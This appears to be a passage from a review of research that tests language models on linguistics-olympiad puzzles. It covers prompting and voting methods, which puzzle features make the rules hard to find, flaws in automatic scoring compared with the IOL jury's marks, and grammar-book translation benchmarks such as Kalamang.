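Garnham and Shareghi also gave each model the puzzle and the different answers it had given, and asked it to choose the best or rank them all. For all three models, both methods did worse than voting. Ranking lowered Gemini's score below its average for a single attempt. The models often scored each answer between 0 and 1 instead of ranking them.

The models' written reasoning suggests why judging didn't help. A judge generally had to solve the puzzle again and then pick the answer closest to its own, so judging was little better than making one more attempt. In some other fields, checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

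Checking a proposed rule might be easier than working one out. If someone claims that *-ri* marks the plural, a solver can check whether every plural noun in the examples has it. The judges in this experiment saw only the answers, not the rules behind them, so the results don't show whether models can check rules this way.

### Asking for the rules first

The full method separates the two steps. For Rosetta Stone, pattern and monolingual puzzles, it works as follows.

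1. The model receives the data and writes down as many rules as it can, testing each one against every example. It doesn't answer any questions yet.
2. In the same conversation, the model uses these rules to answer the first question.
3. It answers the remaining questions in the same way.
4. The researchers repeat this 32 times and take the most common answers.

Match-up puzzles need a different method because they have no paired examples to start from. The model makes multiple attempts, proposing pairs one at a time and starting with the most likely. After each step, all the attempts continue from the most common choice.

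Gemini benefited most, scoring 36.5% compared with 31.2% for voting alone. Garnham and Shareghi suggest that Gemini can infer more rules than its ordinary answers show, but tends to answer too soon. This is plausible, but the prompt also made the model write more before answering, and the extra computation may have helped regardless of how the model used it.

R1 scored 34.8% with the full method, slightly below the 35.5% it got from plain voting. The difference is about seven question parts. Garnham and Shareghi attribute it mostly to the match-up puzzles, where R1 often failed to give a usable response. On Rosetta Stone and pattern puzzles, asking for the rules made little difference to R1's individual attempts, probably because it often worked that way already. On monolingual puzzles, asking for the rules added 18 points, but these puzzles have only 40 question parts.

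The full method did little to raise scores without the voting. With a single attempt, R1 scored 29.9%, Gemini 23.6% and Llama 11.2%, all close to or below their ordinary averages. Gemini's large improvement therefore came from combining many attempts. Writing down the rules may have made its correct attempts agree more often, without making a typical attempt much better.

Prompting models to reason step by step can also lower their scores. In the IOL-AI Challenge, Sánchez and colleagues found that such prompts lowered teams' scores by 1.55 points on average, while voting raised them by about 2. The written reasoning used up these small models' limited time and made the answers harder to extract.

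In a small test, Khouja and colleagues gave models the correct logic for solving a puzzle and found that this reduced the advantage of the undisguised versions. This fits their suggestion that models rely on knowledge of the language when they can't infer the rules. Models can still make mistakes when given the correct logic, so a test like this also helps show how much of the difficulty lies in applying the rules.

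### Correct answers come in clusters

If a model infers rules and uses them throughout a puzzle, its correct answers should cluster in the attempts where it started with good rules. Garnham and Shareghi tested this on the attempts in which the models had written down rules first. They checked whether a correct answer to the first question part predicted correct answers to later parts in the same attempt. Their regression controlled for difficulty, because correct answers would also cluster on easy puzzles.

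The results are odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the odds ratio is the factor by which a correct first answer multiplies those odds. A ratio of 1 would mean no connection.

| Model | Rosetta Stone | Pattern | Monolingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.60 (1.39–1.86) | 1.55 (1.32–1.82) | 2.70 (1.57–4.64) |
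| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.29 (2.00–2.62) | 1.93 (1.66–2.25) | 18.80 (11.54–30.62) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.34 (1.07–1.67) | 1.30 (1.00–1.68) | 1.92 (0.56–6.56) |

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a later part of a Rosetta Stone puzzle right after a wrong first answer. After a correct first answer, the chance would be about 41% for R1 and 50% for Gemini. On monolingual puzzles, Gemini's odds ratio of 18.80 would raise the same 30% chance to 89%. The paper says this makes a correct answer 18.8 times more likely, but only the odds rise by that factor. The monolingual puzzles are mostly about numbers, and a solver who has worked out what each number word means can answer nearly everything.

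The clusters suggest that R1 and Gemini each used the same inferred rules for several answers. If they had worked out each answer separately, by guessing or by copying a similar example, success on the first would predict little about success on the others after the regression controlled for difficulty.

But correct answers could cluster for other reasons. A model that identifies the word for "dog" may get several translations right without working out any grammar. The first answer also stays in the conversation, so a correct one gives the model another example to imitate. In some attempts, the model may have been more careful or better at putting answers in the required format. Garnham and Shareghi call R1 and Gemini logical reasoners and Llama an illogical one, but the regression isn't enough evidence for that. Llama gave so few correct answers that a cluster would have been hard to detect.

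A better test would be to mark the written rules and check whether the answers follow from them. Garnham and Shareghi left this for later because it would take a lot of expert work.

Choudhary and colleagues made a more direct observation by reading models' answers to an easier set of puzzles. Within a puzzle, the better models either applied a rule about word endings every time or never applied it, whereas the weaker models' correct answers were mostly isolated matches. This pattern suggests that the better models had found some rules and missed others. Extra care or good formatting would not explain why a model makes the same grammatical mistake every time.

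### Features that make the rules hard to find

Choudhary and colleagues studied which features of a puzzle make it hard for models. They used 64 Rosetta Stone puzzles from *modeLing* and *LingOly*, with 629 questions in 41 languages. Two former olympiad contestants solved each puzzle and marked which of 50 grammatical features it involved, such as word order or vowel harmony. The researchers then compared these features with the scores of ten models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date as a measure of ability, but the results may still show which features are difficult.

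Three features of the puzzles predicted the scores. The correlations below are for GPT-4o, which did best, with 49% of answers correct.

- Scores were lower on puzzles with more features involving the structure of words, or morphology (−0.64).
- Scores were lower when more features had only just enough examples to reveal them (−0.57).
- Scores were higher when more of the features also occur in English (+0.26).

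The correlation with morphology held for all ten models, although less strongly for those that did badly on everything. In the puzzle on Engenni, a language of Nigeria, words don't change form, and every model solved it completely. One puzzle on Bangime has a single affix, and most models got every question right except the one that needed it. A puzzle on Ayutla Mixe, from Mexico, has verbs with several affixes, and no model got more than one question right.

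Two puzzles about the order of nouns and adjectives show the effect of English. Most models fully solved the one on Mapudungun, where the adjective comes before the noun, as in English. None solved more than 30% of the one on Mixtepec Zapotec, where the adjective follows the noun. The two rules are equally simple, so a model that had inferred them from the examples should have had little trouble with either puzzle. The models may have used English order without inferring a rule, or may have found the right order but failed to apply it consistently.

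These correlations don't show how much each feature matters by itself, because the analysis looks at features separately and they often occur together. A puzzle with complicated verbs, for example, will often have fewer examples of each ending and less in common with English. The number of features also partly reflects how many rules a solver has to find, and more rules would make a puzzle harder for anyone. The study doesn't compare the models with people on these features.

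### Splitting words into morphemes

Choudhary and colleagues also ran an experiment on morphology, using a space or an @ sign to mark the boundaries between morphemes in nine puzzles on which models had done badly. In the made-up language, this would turn *mikari* into *mika ri*. Every model that had scored above 15% on these puzzles improved. Llama 3 70B's average over the nine rose from about 27% to 50%.

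| Puzzle | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kutenai | 40% | 100% |
| Ilokano | 0% | 33% |
| Guugu Yimithir | 50% | 70% |
| Bangime, first puzzle | 20% | 40% |
| Bangime, second puzzle | 40% | 60% |
| Lardil | 17% | 33% |
| Totonac | 17% | 33% |
| Karelian | 62% | 77% |
| Ayutla Mixe | 0% | 0% |

In one Bangime puzzle, Llama first treated *nejiná* as the word for "swim". Once a boundary separated *ne* from the rest of the word, the model identified *ne* as a person marker and correctly translated "The fish swims".

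Choudhary and colleagues see this improvement as a reason to improve tokenisation, because the chunks that a model reads often don't match the morphemes. But the marked boundaries also reveal part of the solution. The annotators used published grammars and the puzzles' answers to place them, whereas an ordinary solver has to infer where one morpheme ends and the next begins. The improvement therefore shows that segmentation was a major obstacle, but not whether models struggled because of tokenisation or because they had to infer the boundaries.

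A comparison with Khouja and colleagues' test on Aya points towards inference. Their dashes also broke up the chunks but didn't show where the morphemes were, and adding them didn't help. This is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and puzzles. Even with the boundaries marked, the models failed on Ayutla Mixe, where they had to work out what a long series of affixes meant, and on some of the kinship terms in Lardil, an Australian language.

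### Translating into and out of English

Models generally do better translating into English than out of it. Choudhary and colleagues found this, as Şahin and colleagues had in 2020 with older systems.

A solver needs fewer rules to translate into English than into the puzzle's language. A solver can understand *lanuri suto* by recognising *lanu*, *-ri* and *suto*, but to write it, they must also know where the ending goes and whether it changes after a *u*. Someone who knows half of the rules can often understand a sentence but will seldom write one correctly. A model is also fluent in English, so it can turn a few recognised words into a plausible sentence. A correct translation into the puzzle's language is therefore better evidence that the model has worked out the grammar.

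The Komnzo problem at the 2026 IOL is about verb forms. Sánchez and colleagues report that translating from Komnzo into English was the best-solved task for the ten leading entries in the IOL-AI Challenge, but all ten scored zero on translating into Komnzo. These entries ran small models. The larger models the researchers tested also averaged only about 28.5% when translating into Komnzo, although some of them did well when translating into English.

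The commercial models were the strongest overall, but they failed the translation from Komnzo into English according to the automatic score, while several open models earned substantial credit. The task asked for each sentence's meaning "in all possible ways", so the scoring program may have rejected good answers that listed the alternatives differently. The jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a high mark for the whole problem, which would be surprising if it couldn't read the sentences.

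### Writing systems and little-studied languages

Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, compared OpenAI's o1 with UKLO contestants on the *LingOly* puzzles. The model beat the contestants' average for most topics and difficulty levels. They conclude that models like o1 outperform people on every topic except writing systems, at every difficulty level, but their table shows three exceptions. One is phonology at the hardest level, where o1 scored 31% and contestants 37%. The puzzles were also undisguised, so o1 may simply have translated some of them.

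For writing systems, they used 31 further puzzles, in which the solver has to decipher a script.

| Level | Puzzles | Contestants | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (easiest) | 8 | 47.5% | 48.5% | 55.9% |
| Foundation | 12 | 51.3% | 49.4% | 55.4% |
| Intermediate | 13 | 45.8% | 40.7% | 42.3% |
| Advanced | 12 | 27.6% | 21.6% | 22.9% |
| Round 2 (hardest) | 5 | 45.2% | 15.6% | 24.5% |

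Some puzzles appear at two levels. The contestants' lead over the models is small except on the five hardest puzzles. The models received these puzzles as images, so they may have misread the symbols before they reached the linguistic part. The results can't separate errors in reading the images from errors in inference.

Majmudar and Filatova also found that o1 did badly on little-studied languages, such as Wik-Mungkan, which has 1,650 speakers, and Ngkolmpu, which has about a hundred. It scored zero on a puzzle about Maonan because, they argue, it missed clues about different words for males and females. But all three are match-up puzzles in which o1 listed its answers in alphabetical or numerical order. Majmudar and Filatova treated such lists as a sign that the model had given up, and gave no marks even for pairs that happened to be right. The failures may therefore have more to do with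 the match-up format than with how well known the language is.

A Rosetta Stone puzzle on Afrihili, an invented pan-African language with few texts, is a better example. Contestants averaged 89%, while o1 scored 48%. The puzzle evidently gave people enough information to find the rules, so missing information can't explain o1's result, though this is only one puzzle.

Majmudar and Filatova also wrote a small puzzle in which the solver uses Greek place names to decipher the word ΕΛΛΑΔΑ. o1 answered "Elláda" and added that this is the modern Greek word for Greece. The puzzle's data contained no accents, so the accent in the answer must have come from Greek that o1 had learned in training. The correct answer therefore doesn't show that o1 solved the puzzle by matching letters.

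### The same sentences without the pairing

Majmudar and colleagues turned Rosetta Stone puzzles from UKLO into match-up puzzles, keeping the same language and sentences. They added the answers to the list of examples and shuffled the English sentences. The Gilbertese puzzle, for instance, became 12 Gilbertese sentences and 12 English ones in scrambled order. The corpus has 96 puzzles in both formats, and they tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 of them in October 2025.

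The two models usually got most of the answers right on the Rosetta Stone versions, but on the match-up versions they tended to get everything or almost nothing. The paper gives separate scores for 14 of the puzzles, or 28 results for the two models. Sixteen of the match-up results were 100% and six were zero, while every Rosetta Stone result was between 56% and 100%.

The largest drop was on two hard puzzles about morphology. GPT-5 fell from an average of 77.5% on the Rosetta Stone versions to 2% on the match-up versions, and Gemini fell from 93% to 0%. The models found many of the rules when they could see which word went with which meaning, but couldn't find a starting point without this information.

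The all-or-nothing pattern may come from the puzzle format and the scoring, even if models find only part of the grammar. Each correct pair in a match-up puzzle narrows the options for the rest, so a good start tends to lead to a complete solution, while an early mistake uses up a translation that belongs elsewhere. The researchers also gave zero to any answer in perfect alphabetical order, as Majmudar and Filatova had with o1, which removed some partial scores.

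Two experienced high-school solvers showed a similar pattern to the models on 16 of the pairs, although neither saw the same puzzle in both formats. On the two hard morphology puzzles, they averaged 50% for the match-up versions and 97.5% for the Rosetta Stone versions. Overall, the averages in Majmudar and colleagues' table work out at 92% for Rosetta Stone and 87% for match-up, although the paper reports no overall decline for the solvers. They found short words especially hard to match because these had few repeated strings or differences in length to start from. People therefore have trouble with these puzzles too, although less than the models did.

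### What the IOL jurors noticed

In 2026, members of the IOL jury read the models' explanations as well as their answers, which gives the most direct evidence of whether the models worked out the rules. Sánchez and colleagues report that the jurors found several differences between the models' work and the students'.

The models' explanations sometimes changed from one question to the next. In the Yélî Dnye problem, which is about colour terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash first described the language as forming nouns for objects by doubling colour words. When asked explicitly in a later question how the colour terms were formed, it correctly explained that the language makes some by doubling a word and others by using a comparison. It could evidently find the rule, but hadn't used it in its earlier explanations.

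The testing procedure contributed to these contradictions, because Sánchez and colleagues asked for a separate explanation with each task, whereas a student normally writes one for the whole problem. A student who had to start afresh for every question might also be less consistent. But the contradictions show that the model did not apply one analysis of the data throughout, which fits Garnham and Shareghi's finding that repeated attempts often disagree.

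The leading models also missed general patterns. No model identified the Komnzo morpheme *-a-*, which appears in sentences about the less recent past, although some students found patterns this broad. Other explanations were needlessly complicated. Gemini gave the stem of one Komnzo verb as *-näs-* and added a sound change to explain why the *n* was missing from *zwäsath*. The stem is just *-s-*, so no sound change is needed. Such a rule can fit every example in the problem and still give the wrong form for a new verb.

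Some of the criticisms concern presentation more than inference. The models often gave an example where the jury wanted a rule. In the Iquito problem, they quoted one verb in the past tense and one in the future instead of naming the two suffixes, and got no marks. Students can learn these conventions from published solutions. Claude and Gemini used technical terms such as "iambic feet", but not always consistently or as part of a complete analysis. Weaker models made more basic mistakes, such as inventing a term for "completely black" that wasn't in the data.

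Models and students tended to find the same things difficult. For each item in the jury's marking schemes, Sánchez and colleagues compared the share of contestants who earned the mark with the share of AI solutions that did. The rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean exactly the same order of difficulty. They suggest that some of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. This is reasonable, but models and people may still find the rules in different ways, since a rule with only two examples would be hard to infer by any method. The comparison is also coarse, because there were only five AI solutions and two of them earned almost nothing. The order of difficulty also differed in places. Iquito, unlike Komnzo, seemed easier for the students than for the models.

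## What can make a puzzle score misleading?

Most scores in this field come from programs that compare strings of letters, although the IOL jury marked five sets of AI answers by hand in 2026. These programs can give marks to a wrong analysis, or none to a correct answer that the model put on the wrong line.

### Partial credit and exact match

One UKLO puzzle asks for "your iguana", with a plural "your", in Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The puzzle gives *kahma* for "iguana". Ulwa puts the marker *-mana-* inside the noun, so the answer is *kahmanama* (*kah-mana-ma*). Khouja and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*. They describe this as the wrong form of the possessive in the wrong place, presumably *-na* added to the end of *kahma*.

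The chrF score of *kahmana* is about 72 out of 100, because every run of letters in it also occurs in the correct answer. Even copying *kahma* unchanged from the puzzle would score about 46.

But a model could also write *kahmana* by correctly putting *-mana-* after *kah* and then leaving off the last syllable. Exact match would give it zero even though it had found the rule. The word alone doesn't show which mistake the model made, so a marker would have to read the model's explanation or look at its other possessives.

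Exact-match scoring penalises long words most. A solver who gets each morpheme right 90% of the time, independently, will write a five-morpheme verb correctly only 59% of the time.

One could correct a chrF score by subtracting the score that the closest word in the puzzle would have received, which would reduce the credit for *kahmana* from 72 to 26. Exact match needs a different remedy, such as separate marks for the stem, the marker and the marker's position, which someone has to define for each puzzle.

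### Automatic scores and the jury's marks

The 2026 IOL results show how large these errors can be. The table compares the jury's marks with the automatic scores that Sánchez and colleagues calculated for the same answers. Their main score is the geometric mean of exact match and chrF.

| System | Jury | Exact match | chrF | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 68.1 | 82.9 | 75.1 |
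| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 45.0 | 70.6 | 56.4 |
| Four open models combined | 20.3 | 23.2 | 48.5 | 33.5 |
| Competition winner | 5.9 | 12.4 | 31.6 | 19.8 |
| Eleventh-placed entry | 2.5 | not reported | not reported | 14.6 |

The geometric mean was 12 to 14 points too high for the three weak systems and about 4 points too low for the two strong ones. ChrF accounts for much of the excess. On the Iquito problem, the four open models together had a chrF of 83.5 but an exact match of 25, and the jury gave them 22.5% of the marks.

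Exact match gives no credit for partly correct work, and it underrated Opus by 11 points and Gemini by 15. Ramji and Ramji call it the measure closest to olympiad judging, but here that is true only for the weak systems.

Sánchez and colleagues argue that the automatic score underrates strong systems because only the jury gives marks for a correct analysis in prose. The results for individual problems suggest that this is only part of the reason. The program weights 13 tasks equally, so Yélî Dnye, with four tasks, counts for 31% of the automatic total and Komnzo, with two, for 15%. The jury marks every problem out of 20. As percentages of the available marks, the two sets of results are roughly as follows.

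| Problem | Opus, automatic | Opus, jury | Gemini, automatic | Gemini, jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yup'ik | 94% | 92.5% | 70% | 65% |
| Yélî Dnye | 52% | 52.5% | 37% | 45% |
| Iquito | 79% | 77.5% | 60% | 75% |
| Sakurabiat | 100% | 95% | 82% | 65% |
| Komnzo | 60% | 80% | 38% | 52.5% |

The jury and the program agree closely on Opus's scores for every problem except Komnzo. Much of the remaining gap in its total comes from the extra weight on Yélî Dnye, its worst problem. Gemini's results fit the argument about prose better, since the jury gave it higher scores than the program did on three problems. On Sakurabiat, though, Gemini got most of the answers right but lost marks with the jury.

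The jury and the program ranked the five systems in the same order, a rank correlation of 1. This is unlikely to be luck, since a random ranking would match only 1 time in 120. But the test was easy, because the systems ranged from a gold-medal model to one that earned 2.5 points, and almost any sensible score would rank them correctly. For the four systems with published figures, chrF alone and exact match alone each give the correct order.

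The result provides little evidence about models with similar scores. The first and fifth entries in the competition ran the same script apart from whitespace, but scored 19.8 and 16.7. Sánchez and colleagues suggest that differences of about 5 points tend to be meaningful, since that was the smallest gap among the systems the jury marked. To test this properly, a jury would need to mark several models with similar scores.

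### More than one right answer

Opus's low automatic score on Komnzo may come from the answer key, since one of the two tasks asked for every possible translation. Even a puzzle that asks for one translation can have several correct answers. Lian and colleagues reprint an IOL problem on Ubykh that includes these verbs:

| Ubykh | English |
|---|---|
| awəš'tʷən | we give him to you (singular) |
| awəstʷan | I give them to you (singular) |
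| səŝʷəntʷan | he gives me to you (plural) |
| aŝʷəstʷan | I give him to you (plural) |

In the first two verbs, *a-* can mean "him" or "them", and the ending *-an* shows that it means "them". But *-an* also appears when "you" is plural, as in the third verb. The fourth verb has a plural "you", so its ending doesn't show whether the speaker is giving away one person or several, and the verb can also mean "I give them to you". The contest asks for this second translation, but a benchmark that hid the English and accepted only one answer would mark the other correct translation wrong.

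A correct answer can also be marked wrong because it uses a synonym of the word in the key. Lian, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LOBSTER*, a benchmark of IOL problems, that a synonym should count when the solver has to infer a word's meaning. The scoring program in the IOL-AI Challenge compares each answer with every acceptable version in the key and uses the highest score. This works only if the key is complete, so someone who knows the puzzle should read the rejected answers before the score is published.

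### Guessable answers

In the IOL-AI Challenge, nearly every leading entry correctly answered short questions on the Sakurabiat family tree, such as matching people to numbers. The winning entry earned about 27% of the automatic marks on this problem, but only 10% of the jury's marks. On the Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye problems, the ten leading entries earned credit only on matching tasks.

A program can improve its guesses in a matching task without learning any of the language. One leading entry used the model's probability for each option letter to assign the letters without repeats. This is a fair tactic, but the extra marks come from the task's format.

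Random guessing would earn 20.8% on the Warlpiri puzzle in Khouja and colleagues' human trial. One can correct a score *s* for a guessing rate *g* with

corrected score = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

The models averaged 46.7% on the original version and 27.7% on the disguised one. Correcting for guessing reduces these scores to 33% and 9%, so the models had solved very little of the disguised puzzle. The correction assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses at random, but partial knowledge makes real guesses more accurate than random ones. Reporting multiple-choice and written answers separately is safer.

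### Getting the answers out of the model

Most scoring programs compare answers with the key by position. If a model writes "Answers:" above six correct translations, the program may count that heading as the first answer, which shifts every translation down one place and gives all six a score of zero.

Sánchez and colleagues wrote a script that removed item labels, formatting marks and similar clutter from the models' answers. It raised Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 without changing any of its linguistic work. Gemini rose from 49.6 to 56.4, while GPT 5.6 Sol stayed at 52.2. Without the cleaning, GPT would have stayed ahead of Gemini, and the jury might have marked GPT's answers instead, leaving Gemini without its silver-medal result.

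The effect was even larger on *Linguini*, the older set of IOL problems, where Opus's exact-match score rose from 6.9% before cleaning to 26.9% afterwards. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have badly underestimated the model, which later reached a gold-medal score.

Researchers also score unusable answers differently. Khouja and colleagues count them as wrong, including 225 empty responses out of 6,995 from GPT-5. In *LingBench++*, Lian and colleagues left out problems where the model didn't follow the format, so they graded o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on only 89 of the 96 problems. The first method can understate a model's ability, and the second means that models are graded on slightly different sets of problems.

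Competition teams spent much of their effort on output handling. Sánchez and colleagues compared runs by the same team with and without each technique.

| Technique | Average change in score | Teams compared |
|---|---|---|
| Voting over repeated answers | +2.08 | 21 |
| Retrying or reformatting answers | +1.40 | 14 |
| Asking for output in JSON, a structured data format | −4.66 | 10 |

Comparing runs within each team keeps a technique from looking better just because stronger teams used it. But teams also changed other things between runs, so these figures are rough estimates. The gains from voting and retrying are smaller than the 3-point difference between the two runs of the same script. JSON output probably lowered scores because these small models had to get the brackets and quotation marks right as well as the answers.

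The leading entries also turned off the repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to produce text it has already used. The penalty normally stops models from getting stuck in loops, but many languages form words by repetition. If a model working on Yélî Dnye colour terms, some of which double a word, found the right rule, the penalty could still make it less likely to write the right answer. Six of the seven top entries changed this setting, although Sánchez and colleagues don't estimate its effect separately. GLM 4.7 Flash, one of the larger open models they tested, fell into loops without the penalty, so turning it off doesn't suit every model.

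The winning entry scored 19.8, compared with 9.4 for the organisers' best attempt with the same 14-billion-parameter model. The organisers had asked the model to reason step by step. The winner used a shorter prompt that asked only for answers, then sampled up to eight more attempts and changed an answer only when several of them agreed. The step-by-step instruction lowered scores in other teams' runs too, so dropping it probably accounts for part of the improvement.

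A low score from one prompt and one output format is weak evidence that a model can't solve puzzles. Researchers should publish scores from before and after cleaning the models' answers, as Sánchez and colleagues did, along with the number of unusable answers. They should also set the cleaning rules before looking at the test results, since rules written afterwards may favour the models whose mistakes the researchers noticed.

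### Did small models beat larger ones?

Sánchez and colleagues conclude that model size did not determine capability, because entries with 14 billion parameters outperformed models twice their size. The table compares the winning entry's score of 19.8 with the scores of the mid-size models. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Tasks in the right format after cleaning | Score |
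|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, with reasoning | 13 of 14 | 39.8 |
| Glimmer 30B, high reasoning | 12 of 14 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with reasoning | 13 of 14 | 26.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 of 14 | 23.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, without reasoning | 9 of 14 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 14 of 14 | 8.5 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 3 of 14 | 0.0 |

The winner beat only the three lowest scorers. It finished 0.4 points ahead of Qwen 3.6 without reasoning, which got the format wrong on five tasks. With reasoning turned on, Qwen 3.6 beat the winner. GLM 4.7 Flash rarely produced usable answers. DeepSeek R1 is the best example for the claim because it did badly despite formatting its answers correctly, although its output limit was half that of the other mid-size models.

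The comparison also favours the small models. The winner was the best of 590 successful submissions, and teams had a month to improve their entries using feedback on eight of the 14 tasks. The larger models had no such tuning. The results show that careful tuning can make up for some difference in size, but a fair test of scale would require tuning the larger models in the same way.

### Pictures and scripts turned into text

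Many IOL problems include maps, diagrams or unusual scripts, and converting these to text can change the puzzle. *LOBSTER* turns a family tree from a 2024 problem into sentences such as "Man 1 and Woman 1 are married. Their child is Woman 2." A model doesn't have to read the drawing, but it has to work out from a list who is whose cousin, which a student can see in the drawing. The text version could be easier or harder than the original, so a model's score on it isn't directly comparable with the students' scores.

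Conversion can also introduce mistakes. Lian and colleagues report that the *IOLBENCH* version of a 2008 problem gives away the answers and that a 2005 problem has the wrong tone marks. The first mistake would raise scores for reasons unrelated to reasoning, and the second could make the puzzle unsolvable. In *LOBSTER*, they also call most of the problems in *IOLBENCH* ill-formed, though they give only a few examples and are presenting a rival benchmark. Goyal and Dan describe their preparation of *IOLBENCH* as meticulous and keep problems with visual parts in a separate set.

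*LOBSTER* avoids some of these difficulties by leaving out problems that depend entirely on images or on symbols nobody can type, so its scores don't measure performance on those problems. For the rest, the best check is to have an experienced solver work through the converted version before testing any model on it.

### Grading the explanations

*LingBench++* and *LOBSTER*, both from a group at National Taiwan University, use the same 96 IOL problems from 2003 to 2024. The researchers mark explanations as well as final answers, as the IOL jury does.

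1. They break the official solution into a checklist of rules.
2. The model being tested gives its answers and explains the rules it found.
3. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *LOBSTER*, counts how many rules on the checklist the explanation describes correctly.
4. Answers and explanations each count for half of the total.

In *LOBSTER*, which averages five attempts at each problem, the models from 2025 scored as follows.

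| Model | Answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 52.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.2% | 53.2% |
| o4-mini | 19.3% | 33.2% |

All three models scored higher on explanations than on answers. They may have found rules but failed to apply them, or the grader may have been too generous. The correlation between the two scores was 0.50, so a model's answers are only a moderate guide to the quality of its explanations.

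Gemini's total rose from 44.4% to 47.8% when it revised its own solution over six rounds in all. o4-mini's total rose from 25.7% to only 27.6% when it revised its own work, but to 45.7% when it could also read Gemini's solutions. Most of that larger improvement probably reflects Gemini's ability.

Neither benchmark grades the reasoning behind the answers at scale. *LingBench++* proposes rating the reasoning steps from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as whether the model's hypotheses are plausible and whether it notices contradictions. The paper reports trying this on a single problem, where another model gave the solver a 1 or a 2 on every criterion. This illustrates the method but doesn't test it. *LOBSTER* doesn't grade the reasoning and describes how to do so as an open problem.

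Using a model as the grader is also risky. When Khouja and colleagues asked language models to find mistakes in other models' reasoning, the graders missed real errors and flagged sound steps as mistakes. Comparing an explanation with a checklist is easier, but Lian and colleagues don't report how often their grader agreed with a human marker. Their grader also belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it might give higher scores to that model's style. Lian and colleagues reasonably expect the checklist to reduce such bias, but the grading still needs to be checked.

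A score that counts correct rules has no obvious penalty for wrong ones, so a model could raise its score by listing many guesses. A model grader could also easily accept wording that the IOL jury would find too vague. The jurors expect a rule to state exactly what the data support, but the winning competition entry wrote that the Iquito verb "typically" comes after the subject, when it always does in the data. Having IOL jurors mark a sample of the same explanations would show how much this matters.

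A model that has memorised a public solution can reproduce its rules as well as its answers, and even a perfect grader couldn't tell where the model got those rules. Lian and colleagues hope that marking explanations will show whether a model reasoned from the data or relied on something else, but marked explanations are much stronger evidence when the puzzles are unpublished.

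## Do grammar books, invented languages and extinct languages make better tests?

Unpublished olympiad puzzles are scarce, and a model may already know something about the languages they use. Researchers have therefore tested models with grammar books, made-up words, invented languages and texts in extinct languages. Newly invented languages are the safest way to avoid prior knowledge. But most tests that use them state the rules, so they measure whether a model can follow a grammar rather than work one out.

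### Learning Kalamang from one book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar of about 500 pages by the linguist Eline Visser and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. The models could also use a bilingual word list and 400 sentence pairs. *Cartridges* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a compact way of storing long texts, also lists two shorter versions of the book. One has an overview chapter, a table of morphemes and the word list, and the other has the chapters Tanzer and colleagues considered most important for translation.

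The test has 50 sentences in each direction and was originally scored with chrF. For comparison, a person who had studied the same materials translated the sentences. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that this person could have learned from the test sentences while working through them. They also criticise a later comparison by Google's Gemini team, in which a person who wasn't fluent in Kalamang rated both the model's translations and their own.

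A grammar book contains explanations of the rules and translated examples. Aycock and colleagues separated the example sentences and word pairs, which make up less than a fifth of the text, from the explanations. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, different combinations of the material. The scores below use chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and pairs of words, so word order matters more.

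| What the model received | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with a gloss for each word | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 extra pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 extra pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

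The book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English, but scored 3.6 points lower for translating into Kalamang. Glosses, which label the meaning or function of each part of a word, closed most of that gap. The book's explanations alone were better than nothing but no better than a plain word list.

Aycock and colleagues found that the scores closely followed the share of test words that appeared in the prompt. They conclude that the explanations gave no significant advantage beyond the extra vocabulary in them. A test of 100 sentences can't rule out a small benefit, but another of their results suggests that the model was mostly imitating examples. When they gave it five similar example sentences for each word in the sentence to be translated, less than a thousand words in total, it scored 38.9 translating into Kalamang, which was higher than its score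 with the whole book.

A small translation program trained on the book's examples, without the explanations, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Gemini could already translate some Guarani, and giving it the whole Guarani grammar book lowered its score for translating English into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2.

A good Kalamang score is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood a grammar. A bad score is also hard to interpret, because the prompt may not have included a word the model needed. Setters of olympiad puzzles normally make sure the puzzle includes the words solvers need.

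### Finding the rule and using it

Models do benefit from a grammatical explanation when someone has picked out the right one. *LingGym* takes sentences from 18 published grammars, including the Kalamang one, hides a word in each sentence, and asks the model to choose it from four options. In the first version, the model sees only the sentence. Later versions add, in turn, glosses, the grammar passage that the sentence illustrates (with the answer blanked out), and an English translation.

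| Information given | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 29.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| Plus glosses | 30.8% | 48.2% | 46.0% |
| Plus grammatical explanation | 39.4% | 65.5% | 57.3% |
| Plus English translation | 50.3% | 81.2% | 73.9% |

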